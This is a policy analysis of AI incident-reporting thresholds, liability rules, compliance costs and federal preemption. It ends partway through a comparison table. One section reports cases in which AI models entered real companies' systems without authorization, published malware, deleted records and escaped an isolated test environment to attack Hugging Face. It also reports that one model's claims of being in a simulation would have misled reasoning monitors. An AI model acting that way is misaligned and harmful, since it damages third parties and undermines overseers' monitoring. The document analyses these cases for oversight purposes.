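The EU AI Act requires harm too, but defines it more broadly than the states do. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

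- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other harms. It isn't clear how a theft of weights that hasn't yet harmed anyone fits the Act's definition of a serious incident.

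| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Unclear | Report |
| A developer loses control of a model, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report only if another listed harm follows | Report |
| A loss of control injures one person | Report | Report if the injury is serious | Report |
| A model's deception of its developer shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Report | Report only if a listed harm follows | Report |
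| A malfunction destroys $100 million of property, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report only if the developer lost control |
| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but fines only large ones, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a penalty under it. New York's law has the same gap. The FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation. A report filed 30 days late could therefore bring fines of up to $30 million under the bill, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53.

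### The gap below fifty casualties

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation on ten cases, including near misses and slow harms. Under these criteria, five cases warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert to other countries, and three warranted no international response.

One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on the study's five-point scale, so a rule that counted only actual harm would have missed the warning, even though the harm could have rated 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

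The study's criteria require immediate escalation for three kinds of event, before anyone knows whether harm has followed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a rule is justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The theft of weights in the earlier example meets all three conditions if the thieves are capable. The developer knows about the theft and the hospital knows about the patient, but neither can connect the two.

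The study also finds a gap below SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. Its example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That breach falls in the gap only if no more than 50 of the injuries are serious, and SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury". The gap is narrower for losses of control, which are reportable if they cause even one bodily injury, but it is wide for everything else. An autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer.

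The EU's definition has no high numerical threshold, but Gomez and colleagues argue that developers can't test whether an incident meets some of its terms. To know whether a chatbot had breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company would have to list all those obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is similarly hard to assess, because developers see conversations, not medical records. Lawyers can work with such terms after an incident, but an engineer deciding whether it triggers a two-day reporting deadline needs more concrete criteria.

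#### A graduated alternative from finance

Gomez and colleagues find a middle course in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whose rules set several moderate thresholds instead of one very high one:

- more than 10% of the users of a service, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function
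- effects in at least two EU countries
- losses of more than €100,000

Under DORA, an incident generally counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. Suppose a payment app fails for 30 hours in one country, affecting 120,000 clients and costing €40,000. The company must report the failure because it crosses the thresholds for clients and duration. If the same failure lasts one hour, affects 20,000 of the app's million clients and costs no more than €40,000, it crosses none. A successful malicious intrusion that could lead to lost data can count as major without crossing a second threshold, if it affects a critical service.

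Most of these quantities are in a company's own records, and the outcome doesn't depend on any single number. But AI developers couldn't adopt the figures unchanged. For a chatbot with a billion users, 100,000 people is only 0.01% of the total, and almost any fault affects users in two countries, so a brief outage that stopped people from getting recipes would count as major. Yet the study's example of 10,000 harmed users would fall below the client threshold unless the service had fewer than 100,000 users. An AI version would need higher thresholds for inconvenience and much lower ones for injury.

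Gomez and colleagues both wrote the criteria and applied them to the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. Ten cases can't show how often a rule would miss incidents or raise false alarms, but they do show that the definitions have gaps, since one counterexample is enough for that.

### When models broke into real companies

These definitions can be applied to four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

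One of the four models published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Another mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. The fourth, an early version of an older model, broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

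OpenAI had a larger incident in July, when its models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a security test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

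#### Applying the state definitions

Snow's conclusion follows from the text of SB 53. As far as the companies have disclosed, nobody died or suffered bodily injury in any of these cases, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident, whether or not the developers had lost control.

It also complicates Sam McCandlish's complaint that the threshold of 10^26 operations left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Even if California had lowered that threshold to 10^25, it would not have required a report of a loss of control that injured nobody, so the definition of an incident needs to change as well as the definition of a frontier model.

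Deception is the only kind of incident for which it is unclear whether Anthropic's four cases qualify. Anthropic found that none of its models had tried to conceal evidence of their actions, which suggests that they don't. But the model that published the malicious software, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later tested some new monitors that read models' reasoning, they would have missed the incident because these statements led them to classify it as causing no real harm. An analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements might not always have matched its internal state.

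On the present evidence, that probably does not amount to "deceptive techniques" against the developer, because a model can mislead a monitor by reasoning badly without trying to deceive anyone. A regulator would also have to show that the episode increased catastrophic risk. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents independently and could find evidence that changes this assessment.

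New York's current definition would give the same results once it takes effect. Its discarded definition would have been more likely to cover the incidents, because a test environment accidentally connected to the internet looks like a critical failure of technical controls. The developer or regulator would still have had to decide whether the failure was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

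#### The federal bill and the EU rules

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control," so whether these incidents would count depends on how the term is read. OpenAI's incident fits the ordinary meaning well because its models got out of the isolated environment the company had put them in. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. Its models entered systems without authorization, and the company didn't notice until it searched its records months later. But the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and people had left the connection open. A developer deciding whether to report would want a clearer definition. The bill would also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

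The EU definition could cover the case of the downloaded data and deleted records, either as serious harm to property or as a breach of data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. Whether it does depends on how serious the loss was and whose data it was. The Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks under its five-day deadline, which makes a report more likely. But one of Anthropic's four models was an internal research model, and the EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. It is uncertain whether they apply to an unreleased model during testing.

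#### Should near misses count?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake to replace SB 1047 with the narrower SB 53, which didn't cover the OpenAI attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 1047 had a list of near misses much like New York's original one.

A narrow definition of a reportable incident has advantages. If companies had to report every odd thing a model did in a test, officials would receive thousands of reports and might overlook the important ones. A report about a weakness in a company's security is also useful to thieves if it leaks. And a company that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit may prefer not to investigate closely.

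Anthropic's search gives some idea of how many reports a well-drafted rule might produce. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests and training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A duty to report unauthorized entry into a real outside system would therefore have produced four reports, while a duty to report everything the first stage flagged would have produced 9.2 million, too many to be useful. The figures come from one company, and its automated reviewer could have missed cases, but they suggest that the number of reports depends far more on the rule's wording than on whether the law requires injury.

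The other objections have partial answers. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Gomez and colleagues point to aviation's international rules, which go further on blame by having investigators examine near misses to prevent accidents, not to assign fault.

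A reporting duty still works only if someone looks for incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't search for incidents never has to report them. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have almost all the early evidence of most AI incidents and the least incentive to share it. A near-miss rule would work better with a duty to search test records regularly.

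A short deadline also means some early reports will be wrong. Anthropic published its first account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehavior. By September the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. SB 53 lets a company amend its report when it learns more but doesn't require it to. DORA handles this better by requiring an early notice, an update and a final report.

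### Who pays for the damage

Reporting laws don't compensate the people who were harmed. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it. Both leave other laws in place, so an injured person can still sue a company, for instance for negligence or for selling a defective product.

An event can fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's own AI safety law didn't require the company to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

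Legislators could also write special liability rules for the worst events. Such rules can make it easier or harder for victims to recover their losses, and there is an example of each.

#### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Act requires reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In return it caps their total liability, currently at roughly $16 billion per accident. In 1966 Congress added the category most relevant here, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but the cap applies whether or not an accident falls into it.

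An extraordinary nuclear occurrence is an event in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds both a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial damage to people or property there. If the NRC makes that finding, the companies involved can no longer defend themselves by arguing that they took reasonable care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that the victim sued too late under a short state deadline. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries and how much they lost.

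The NRC's regulations put figures on both conditions. For radiation, one test is whether someone off the site could have received a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem, a unit of radiation dose. For damage, any one of these is enough:

- the death or hospitalization of at least five people within 30 days
- losses of $2.5 million for one person or $5 million in total
- losses of $5,000 each for at least 50 people, with a total of at least $1 million

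These figures are much lower than SB 53's. Five hospitalizations can meet the damage condition for a nuclear accident, while a catastrophic AI risk requires more than 50 casualties. The lower threshold makes sense if a finding of extraordinary harm exists to help victims, since there is little reason to reserve that help for larger disasters.

The worst accident at a US commercial reactor happened in March 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and many thousands of people left their homes. Yet in April 1980 the NRC determined that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The NRC puts the largest likely dose off the site at less than 0.1 rem, compared with the threshold of 20 rem. The evacuation and lost business were expensive, and insurers later settled economic claims for around $20 million, but the test required high radiation off the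 site as well as financial losses.

One can read the decision as a success, because the special rules were for radiation injuries, little radiation had escaped, and people with ordinary losses could still sue or settle. About 2,000 people also brought injury claims, which eventually failed for lack of adequate evidence that radiation had made them ill. They would still have needed that evidence if the NRC had made a finding.

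The less favorable reading is that the law defined an extraordinary event by one physical mechanism, and an accident then did most of its damage in another way. The AI statutes carry the same risk because they rely on lists of weapons, autonomous crimes and escapes from control. An AI failure that closed a country's banks for a week might cost billions without fitting any entry on those lists.

#### A shield for the largest harms

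According to news coverage, Illinois's Senate Bill 3444 would have used a severity threshold for the opposite purpose, to protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill, which is separate from the frontier law that Illinois enacted in July 2026, defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have been protected only if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

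On that account, the important gap is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and is less serious than recklessness. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a standard safeguard and a criminal uses its model to kill people. If 60 people die, their families can sue for negligence. If the same carelessness leads to 160 deaths, the shield applies and the families must prove recklessness, which is much harder.

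There are still serious arguments for limiting liability. A single judgment could bankrupt a company whose model is otherwise very useful, and insurers may refuse to cover a risk that nobody can estimate. When someone deliberately misuses a model, that person is more to blame than the developer. Limiting liability only for companies that publish safety reports also gives them a reason to publish. And jurors may find it obvious in hindsight that a company should have prevented a disaster, even if its precautions were reasonable at the time.

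The case against is mainly about incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $2 billion = $30 million a year

A company that would have to pay for the whole disaster saves money by buying the safeguard. Courts use similar reasoning in some negligence cases, asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A shield against negligence claims removes the company's saving unless omitting the safeguard would be reckless, though the company might still buy it to protect its reputation.

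A cap also weakens the incentive. If the company's liability stopped at $500 million, its expected saving would be 0.015 × $500 million = $7.5 million, less than the safeguard costs. A startup with only $500 million in assets has much the same incentive even without a cap, because it can't pay more than it has. This is the best argument for copying Price-Anderson's compulsory insurance and shared fund along with its liability cap. They ensure that victims receive something, whereas a liability shield alone would leave them with the loss. An insurer that expects to pay also has its own reasons to inspect a company's precautions.

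Publishing a safety report is also weak evidence of safety, because a company could follow a vague plan and still omit an obvious precaution. A liability shield would be easier to defend if it required an independent finding that the precautions were adequate.

The two designs also give the parties opposite incentives when they argue about the size of a disaster. After Three Mile Island, a finding of extraordinary harm would have helped the victims, so they had reason to argue that the damage was substantial. Under the reported terms of SB 3444, a developer facing claims for 95 deaths and serious injuries would benefit from showing that the total was at least 100.

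## What does each trigger cost, do firms steer around it, and who favours which?

The number of companies a law burdens depends more on how high its threshold is than on what the threshold measures. If outside estimates of the number of frontier developers are right, SB 53's heavier duties apply to at most about ten US companies. The Digital Services Act covered 19 services in its first round of designations and several more since. Lower thresholds, such as China's 100,000 monthly users for companion apps, cover more companies. California's labeling law no longer has a threshold for providers and covers every generative AI system publicly available in the state.

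Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 that, like SB 53, has a narrow reach. Its main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most companies that only use AI would not have to meet its requirements for frontier developers, according to a law firm's commentary, McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

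| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must produce | What the regulator must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Services with 45 million EU users | Yearly risk assessment and audit, advertising archive, data for researchers | Whether the company's measures reduce a wide range of social harms |
| China's companion rules | Services with 100,000 monthly or 1 million registered users | Safety assessment | Whether the service protects vulnerable users |
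| SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks | Whether the company published its plan and followed it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, release reports, audits every six months | Whether the auditors are independent and competent |

### The work for companies and regulators

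The Digital Services Act probably requires more work from each company it covers than SB 53 does. Very large services must examine a wide range of social harms, while frontier developers under SB 53 can concentrate on a short list of dangers and decide how much testing to promise.

SB 53 also requires less expertise from its regulator. Officials don't need to know much about biology or cyberattacks to check whether a company has published a framework. The European Commission has to decide whether a company's measures against a social harm are effective, which is difficult even for specialists.

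The federal draft would leave most of the technical judgment to private auditors called independent verification organizations, which the FRONTIER Act would also use. They would check whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke a license for lack of independence or obsolete methods. CAISI would therefore still need experts who could recognize a poor audit.

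The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The $100 million comes to $10 million a year for each of ten companies, although the center would also write standards and evaluate foreign AI systems. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

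Auditors would also be scarce at first. Illinois gave them about a year and a half to build expertise before its audits begin in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The federal draft would allow one year and would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That protection could attract firms to a risky new business, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

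The cost of these duties is hard to measure because much of it is the time of managers and engineers who also do other work. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the cost when they oppose a law. Economists avoid both problems by studying how firms behave near a threshold.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, many labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Among other duties, the firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and report its labor contracts to the government every month. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost. Their main results come from data on manufacturers in 2000.

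In the French data, firms of a given size are normally about 3.5 times as common as firms twice that size. This pattern breaks at 50 employees. There are too many firms with 49 employees, too few with 50 to 58, and fewer than expected at every larger size. Firms just below the threshold are also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

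The shortage of larger firms makes it possible to estimate the cost. A one-time expense would persuade some firms to stop at 49, but it wouldn't shrink firms that had decided to grow well beyond that. An expense for every worker acts like a tax on wages and makes all the larger firms somewhat smaller. In the economists' model, the number of larger firms, as a share of the number expected without the rules, is:

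(1 + *t*)^(−(*β* − 1)/(1 − *θ*))

Here *t* is the cost per worker as a share of the wage, and *β* measures how quickly firms become rarer as size increases (about 1.8). *θ* measures how much output rises when a firm adds workers. At the study's main value of 0.8, 10% more workers produce about 8% more output. If *t* is 2.3%, the formula gives 1.023^−4, or about 0.91. A shortage of roughly 9% therefore implies that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor.

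The total cost jumps by only about a fifth of one average annual wage at the 50th worker, so even a modest cost can visibly change how firms behave.

The 2.3% figure is less certain than the bunching at 49 because it depends on *θ*, which the economists took from earlier research. The cost is 0.7% if *θ* is 0.9 and 5.9% if it is 0.5. They also estimate that the rules reduce GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely, but these estimates leave out wider benefits such as lower public healthcare costs from fewer accidents. France may also be an unusually clear case. Studies of other countries, including Italy and Portugal, found slower growth among firms just below a threshold but little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes.

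False reporting probably explains little of the pattern. Firms just below the threshold invested more per worker and had employees work about 3.6% more hours, and they had no reason to falsify those figures. France also had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Some owners may have split their businesses into smaller companies, but independent firms bunched at 49 employees too.

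### Would an AI company turn users away?

A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees saves wages as well as compliance costs. A chatbot company that stops accepting users usually loses income and sends those people to a competitor. A user threshold should therefore hold back only services that would otherwise end up slightly above it. A rough guide is:

users worth giving up = yearly cost of the duties ÷ yearly profit per user

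Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Digital Services Act's strict duties cost a company €20 million a year and each EU user brings in €4 of annual profit. Avoiding the duties would be worth losing up to 5 million users, so the company would stay below the 45-million-user threshold only if it otherwise expected between 45 million and 50 million. ChatGPT, with 159.1 million search users, was far above that range.

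For a companion app in China, suppose the assessment costs $50,000 a year and each monthly user brings in $1. An app that expected between 100,000 and 150,000 users would then earn more by staying just below 100,000. That range is much wider in proportion to the threshold, and small apps are far more common than giant ones, so low user thresholds probably change more companies' behavior. The calculation is different for users who bring in no profit, and a company that loses money on free accounts might gladly limit them.

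Lowering its reported user count costs a firm less than losing real users. Zalando and the European Commission used different methods to count the same website's users, and their results differed by a factor of almost three. A service near a threshold could therefore gain a lot by choosing a method that gives a lower count.

Firms can also manipulate revenue. Garicano and colleagues note that hiding taxable revenue is much easier than hiding workers, who are physically present and have contracts. Hiding revenue is less of a concern for a company with $500 million in revenue, because auditors and investors examine its accounts. Such a company is more likely to change the timing of its sales. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company just over the threshold could move a large sale from December to January and postpone its heavier duties by a year.

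Spending is easier to hold down, because cutting it saves money. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent $1.01 billion over three years could avoid the yearly audit by postponing a little more than $10 million of work. This might not work for long, because the bill repeats the test every month and a developer that kept postponing research would fall behind its rivals.

Of the triggers, training compute is most like a French firm's head count, because a developer chooses the size of its training run. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be almost as good as one trained with 10^26. But a model below the threshold isn't by itself evidence of avoidance. Anthropic attributes its many models below 10^26 to its efficiency, and a company trying to escape the law would be unlikely to recommend a lower threshold, as Anthropic has.

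It is hard to use the French method to test whether AI developers deliberately stay below thresholds. The economists compared about 200,000 manufacturers, but there are only five to ten frontier developers, too few to show a bulge just below a threshold, and companies rarely publish their training compute. China has more companion apps than there are frontier developers, so the apps would be a better subject if regulators released user figures.

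### Who supports which rules

OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on catastrophic risk but endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). It calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the country follows in practice.

Large developers have good reasons to accept the California, New York and Illinois laws. They can write much the same documents for all three states, and their legal exposure is limited because, as MultiState points out, only a state's attorney general can enforce the laws and individuals can't sue under them. But Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, so self-interest in light rules doesn't fully explain developers' positions.

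Engine, which represents startups, thinks the shared standard "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else". It worries that rules for the biggest models also affect the startups that build products on them. Higher prices are probably a much smaller danger to those startups than a government blocking the model their product depends on. If compliance cost a developer $20 million a year and it sold $10 billion of access to its models, passing on the whole cost would raise prices by 0.2%. The three state laws don't provide for blocking models, but some federal proposals do.

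The French study found that firms below the threshold gained from the rules, because larger competitors bore the cost and wages fell. A startup that competes with a large developer might gain similarly, but one that buys from the developer probably would not.

Startups have a stronger complaint about laws on how people use AI. Engine counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law. Oregon lets individuals sue. By Engine's account, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets people claim $150,000 in damages. A small company with customers in a dozen states may need legal advice on each state's law. User thresholds could exempt the smallest companies from some of these duties, but their customers would then have less protection.

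Industry and safety groups disagree about the federal draft's audits. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supports the effort in general but calls the auditing "aggressive" and fears it could expose trade secrets, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft partly addresses this by letting developers put reasonable security limits on auditors' access. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, favors the audits and praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control.

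Other critics care more about products that many people already use. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, emphasizes child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre study of reach and the Verfassungsblog article on ChatGPT favored giving more weight to how widely people use a system. These critics think a law that covers only catastrophes neglects effects that users may already be experiencing.

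### Preemption and the line between development and use

The same division appears in the dispute over preemption, Congress's power to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

The Great American AI Act proposed a narrower restriction, which would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development would have meant whatever a developer did or directed before deployment. States could have kept their laws on AI use and their general laws, and people could still have brought common-law claims such as negligence.

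Laws on catastrophic risk mostly regulate developers, and many of the duties they impose apply before release. The draft would therefore have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Laws on how services treat their users, such as most rules on companion chatbots, would have stayed with the states.

The line between development and use doesn't match the two kinds of trigger exactly. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office lists the watermark part of California's SB 942 among the laws the draft would preempt. When the draft came out, SB 942's duties were due to apply only to providers with more than a million monthly users. That threshold wouldn't have protected the watermark part from preemption, because a provider has to build the watermark into its system before release.

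Courts would have had trouble with other laws too. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that a rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would usually survive, but that one requiring changes to training or design might not. If a state required companion apps to respond safely to suicidal users, a company could add a filter to the finished product. But if only retraining the model worked well enough, the company could argue that the state was regulating development.

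#### The objections

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that state laws set a minimum that other states can exceed, while the draft would set a maximum and prevent states from responding to new dangers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft gave up "existing and future" protections for children and consumers and got nothing in return. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

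Opposition in Congress came from both parties. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support the draft because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (*STATEMENT*, 2026).

#### The sponsors' reply

Obernolte and Trahan argued in an article that AI's risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Trahan's office added that the federal government could implement these standards better and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. Representative Erin Houchin, another supporter, warned that 50 different state laws could make the United States fall behind China. She also said the draft preserved states' ability to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion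 draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Houchin's patchwork argument is weakest for the laws the draft would have replaced. Those three frontier laws are nearly identical, while chatbot laws, which vary much more, would mostly have stayed in place. The sponsors have a better case about future laws, because other states may choose different tests. Michigan's bill, for example, uses spending instead of compute.

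Haworth's objection is too broad, because the draft would have left most laws on how people use AI in place. The objection is stronger for protections that require changes to a model's training. States would also have received something in return, since the draft was stricter than their frontier laws in several ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and developers would have had to report some critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Its audits would have been more frequent than Illinois's and would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

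But the draft was weaker in other ways. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York, and it did not require them to report a model deceiving its developer. DLA Piper notes that the draft's reporting and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with its ban on state laws. If Congress then failed to renew them, states could regulate development again, but they would have been unable to improve their own rules for three years.

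#### After the draft

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan later released an updated version that would set a federal minimum, according to Hashim and colleagues. That change addresses Carson's main objection if states can exceed the minimum.

Senators were also negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. If the final bill overrides only state laws on AI development,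 it will replace state catastrophe rules with federal ones. If it also overrides state laws on AI use, people could lose state protections against everyday harms and get federal rules that cover only catastrophes.

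## Can one legal system use both triggers?

One legal system can use both a user threshold and a test of danger, as the EU does. Legislators who combine them can impose the same duties on every company that meets either test, or only on companies that meet both. They can also attach separate duties to each test, or add duties in steps as a company or its models grow.

### Four ways to combine the tests

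Some invented error rates show how much depends on the choice between "either" and "both". Suppose a user threshold misses 40% of the companies that a law ought to cover and wrongly includes 10% of the others. A capability test misses 30% and wrongly includes 5%. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Companies wrongly missed | Companies wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
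| User threshold only | 40% | 10% |
| Capability test only | 30% | 5% |
| Either test | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both tests | 58% | 0.5% |

If one test misses a company in 40% of cases and the other in 30%, and the misses are independent, a company escapes an "either" rule in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases. It escapes a "both" rule in 58% of cases, because a miss by either test is enough. Real tests overlap, since the most popular chatbots run largely on the most capable models, so the combined figures would be less extreme.

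An "either" rule suits dangers that would cause great harm if missed. It is also harder to avoid, because a company has to stay below both thresholds. The EU AI Act works this way if Article 51 is read broadly, so that the Commission can designate a model for either its capabilities or its impact. The rule includes more companies by mistake, and it imposes identical duties on companies that qualify for different reasons. For example, a chatbot company that rents its model might have to explain how it protects weights it doesn't hold.

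Requiring both tests spares companies that can't afford the duties, and SB 53 combines compute with revenue for its heavier duties. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, similarly requires 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year, on top of financial tests. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could come under that law next. But a law that required both many users and high capability would not cover an unreleased model that could help someone make a virus, or a mediocre chatbot that 60 million people confide in. A company could also escape the law by staying below whichever threshold was easier to avoid.

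If each trigger has its own duties, a company's duties match the reason it is regulated. The provider of a popular service examines the service's effects on users, and the developer of a powerful model tests it for dangerous capabilities. If one trigger wrongly includes a company, the company bears only that trigger's duties. However, a company may have to assess the same product twice, and both sets of duties can miss the same harm.

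Splitting duties into steps gives companies less reason to avoid each threshold. In the earlier example, a company facing duties that cost €20 million a year could profit by turning away up to 5 million users who each brought in €4 of profit. If legislators split those duties into four steps of €5 million, avoiding one step would justify turning away at most 1.25 million users. But regulators would have more thresholds to measure and revise, and if every company has to pass the lowest step to reach the others, a company wrongly left out of that step also escapes all the steps above it. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the largest developers must meet the requirements of all three tiers, but a company that stays below 10^26 operations is in none of them. DORA's graduated thresholds for financial incidents depend less on any one measure.

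### Five developers under four laws

The differences are easier to see with five hypothetical developers. All do business in California and the EU, and their revenue and spending have been the same for three years.

| Developer | Largest model it has trained (operations) | Monthly EU users | Revenue per year | AI development spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app on a licensed model | None | 3 million | $30 million | $5 million |
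| Rich laboratory whose model only staff use | 2 × 10^26 | None | $600 million, from other products | $2 billion |
| Open-weight developer with a highly capable model | 6 × 10^25 | Unknown | $200 million | $500 million |
| Search chatbot on another firm's model | None | 60 million | $900 million | $200 million |
| Large laboratory with its own search chatbot | 5 × 10^26 | 100 million | $20 billion | $15 billion |

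The companion app doesn't search the web or publish its users' content. The user figures for the two search chatbots cover only people who use the search function. The next table gives the results for the strict duties of the Digital Services Act, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, SB 53, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Developer | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
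|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | No | No | No | No |
| Staff-only laboratory | No | Doubtful | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
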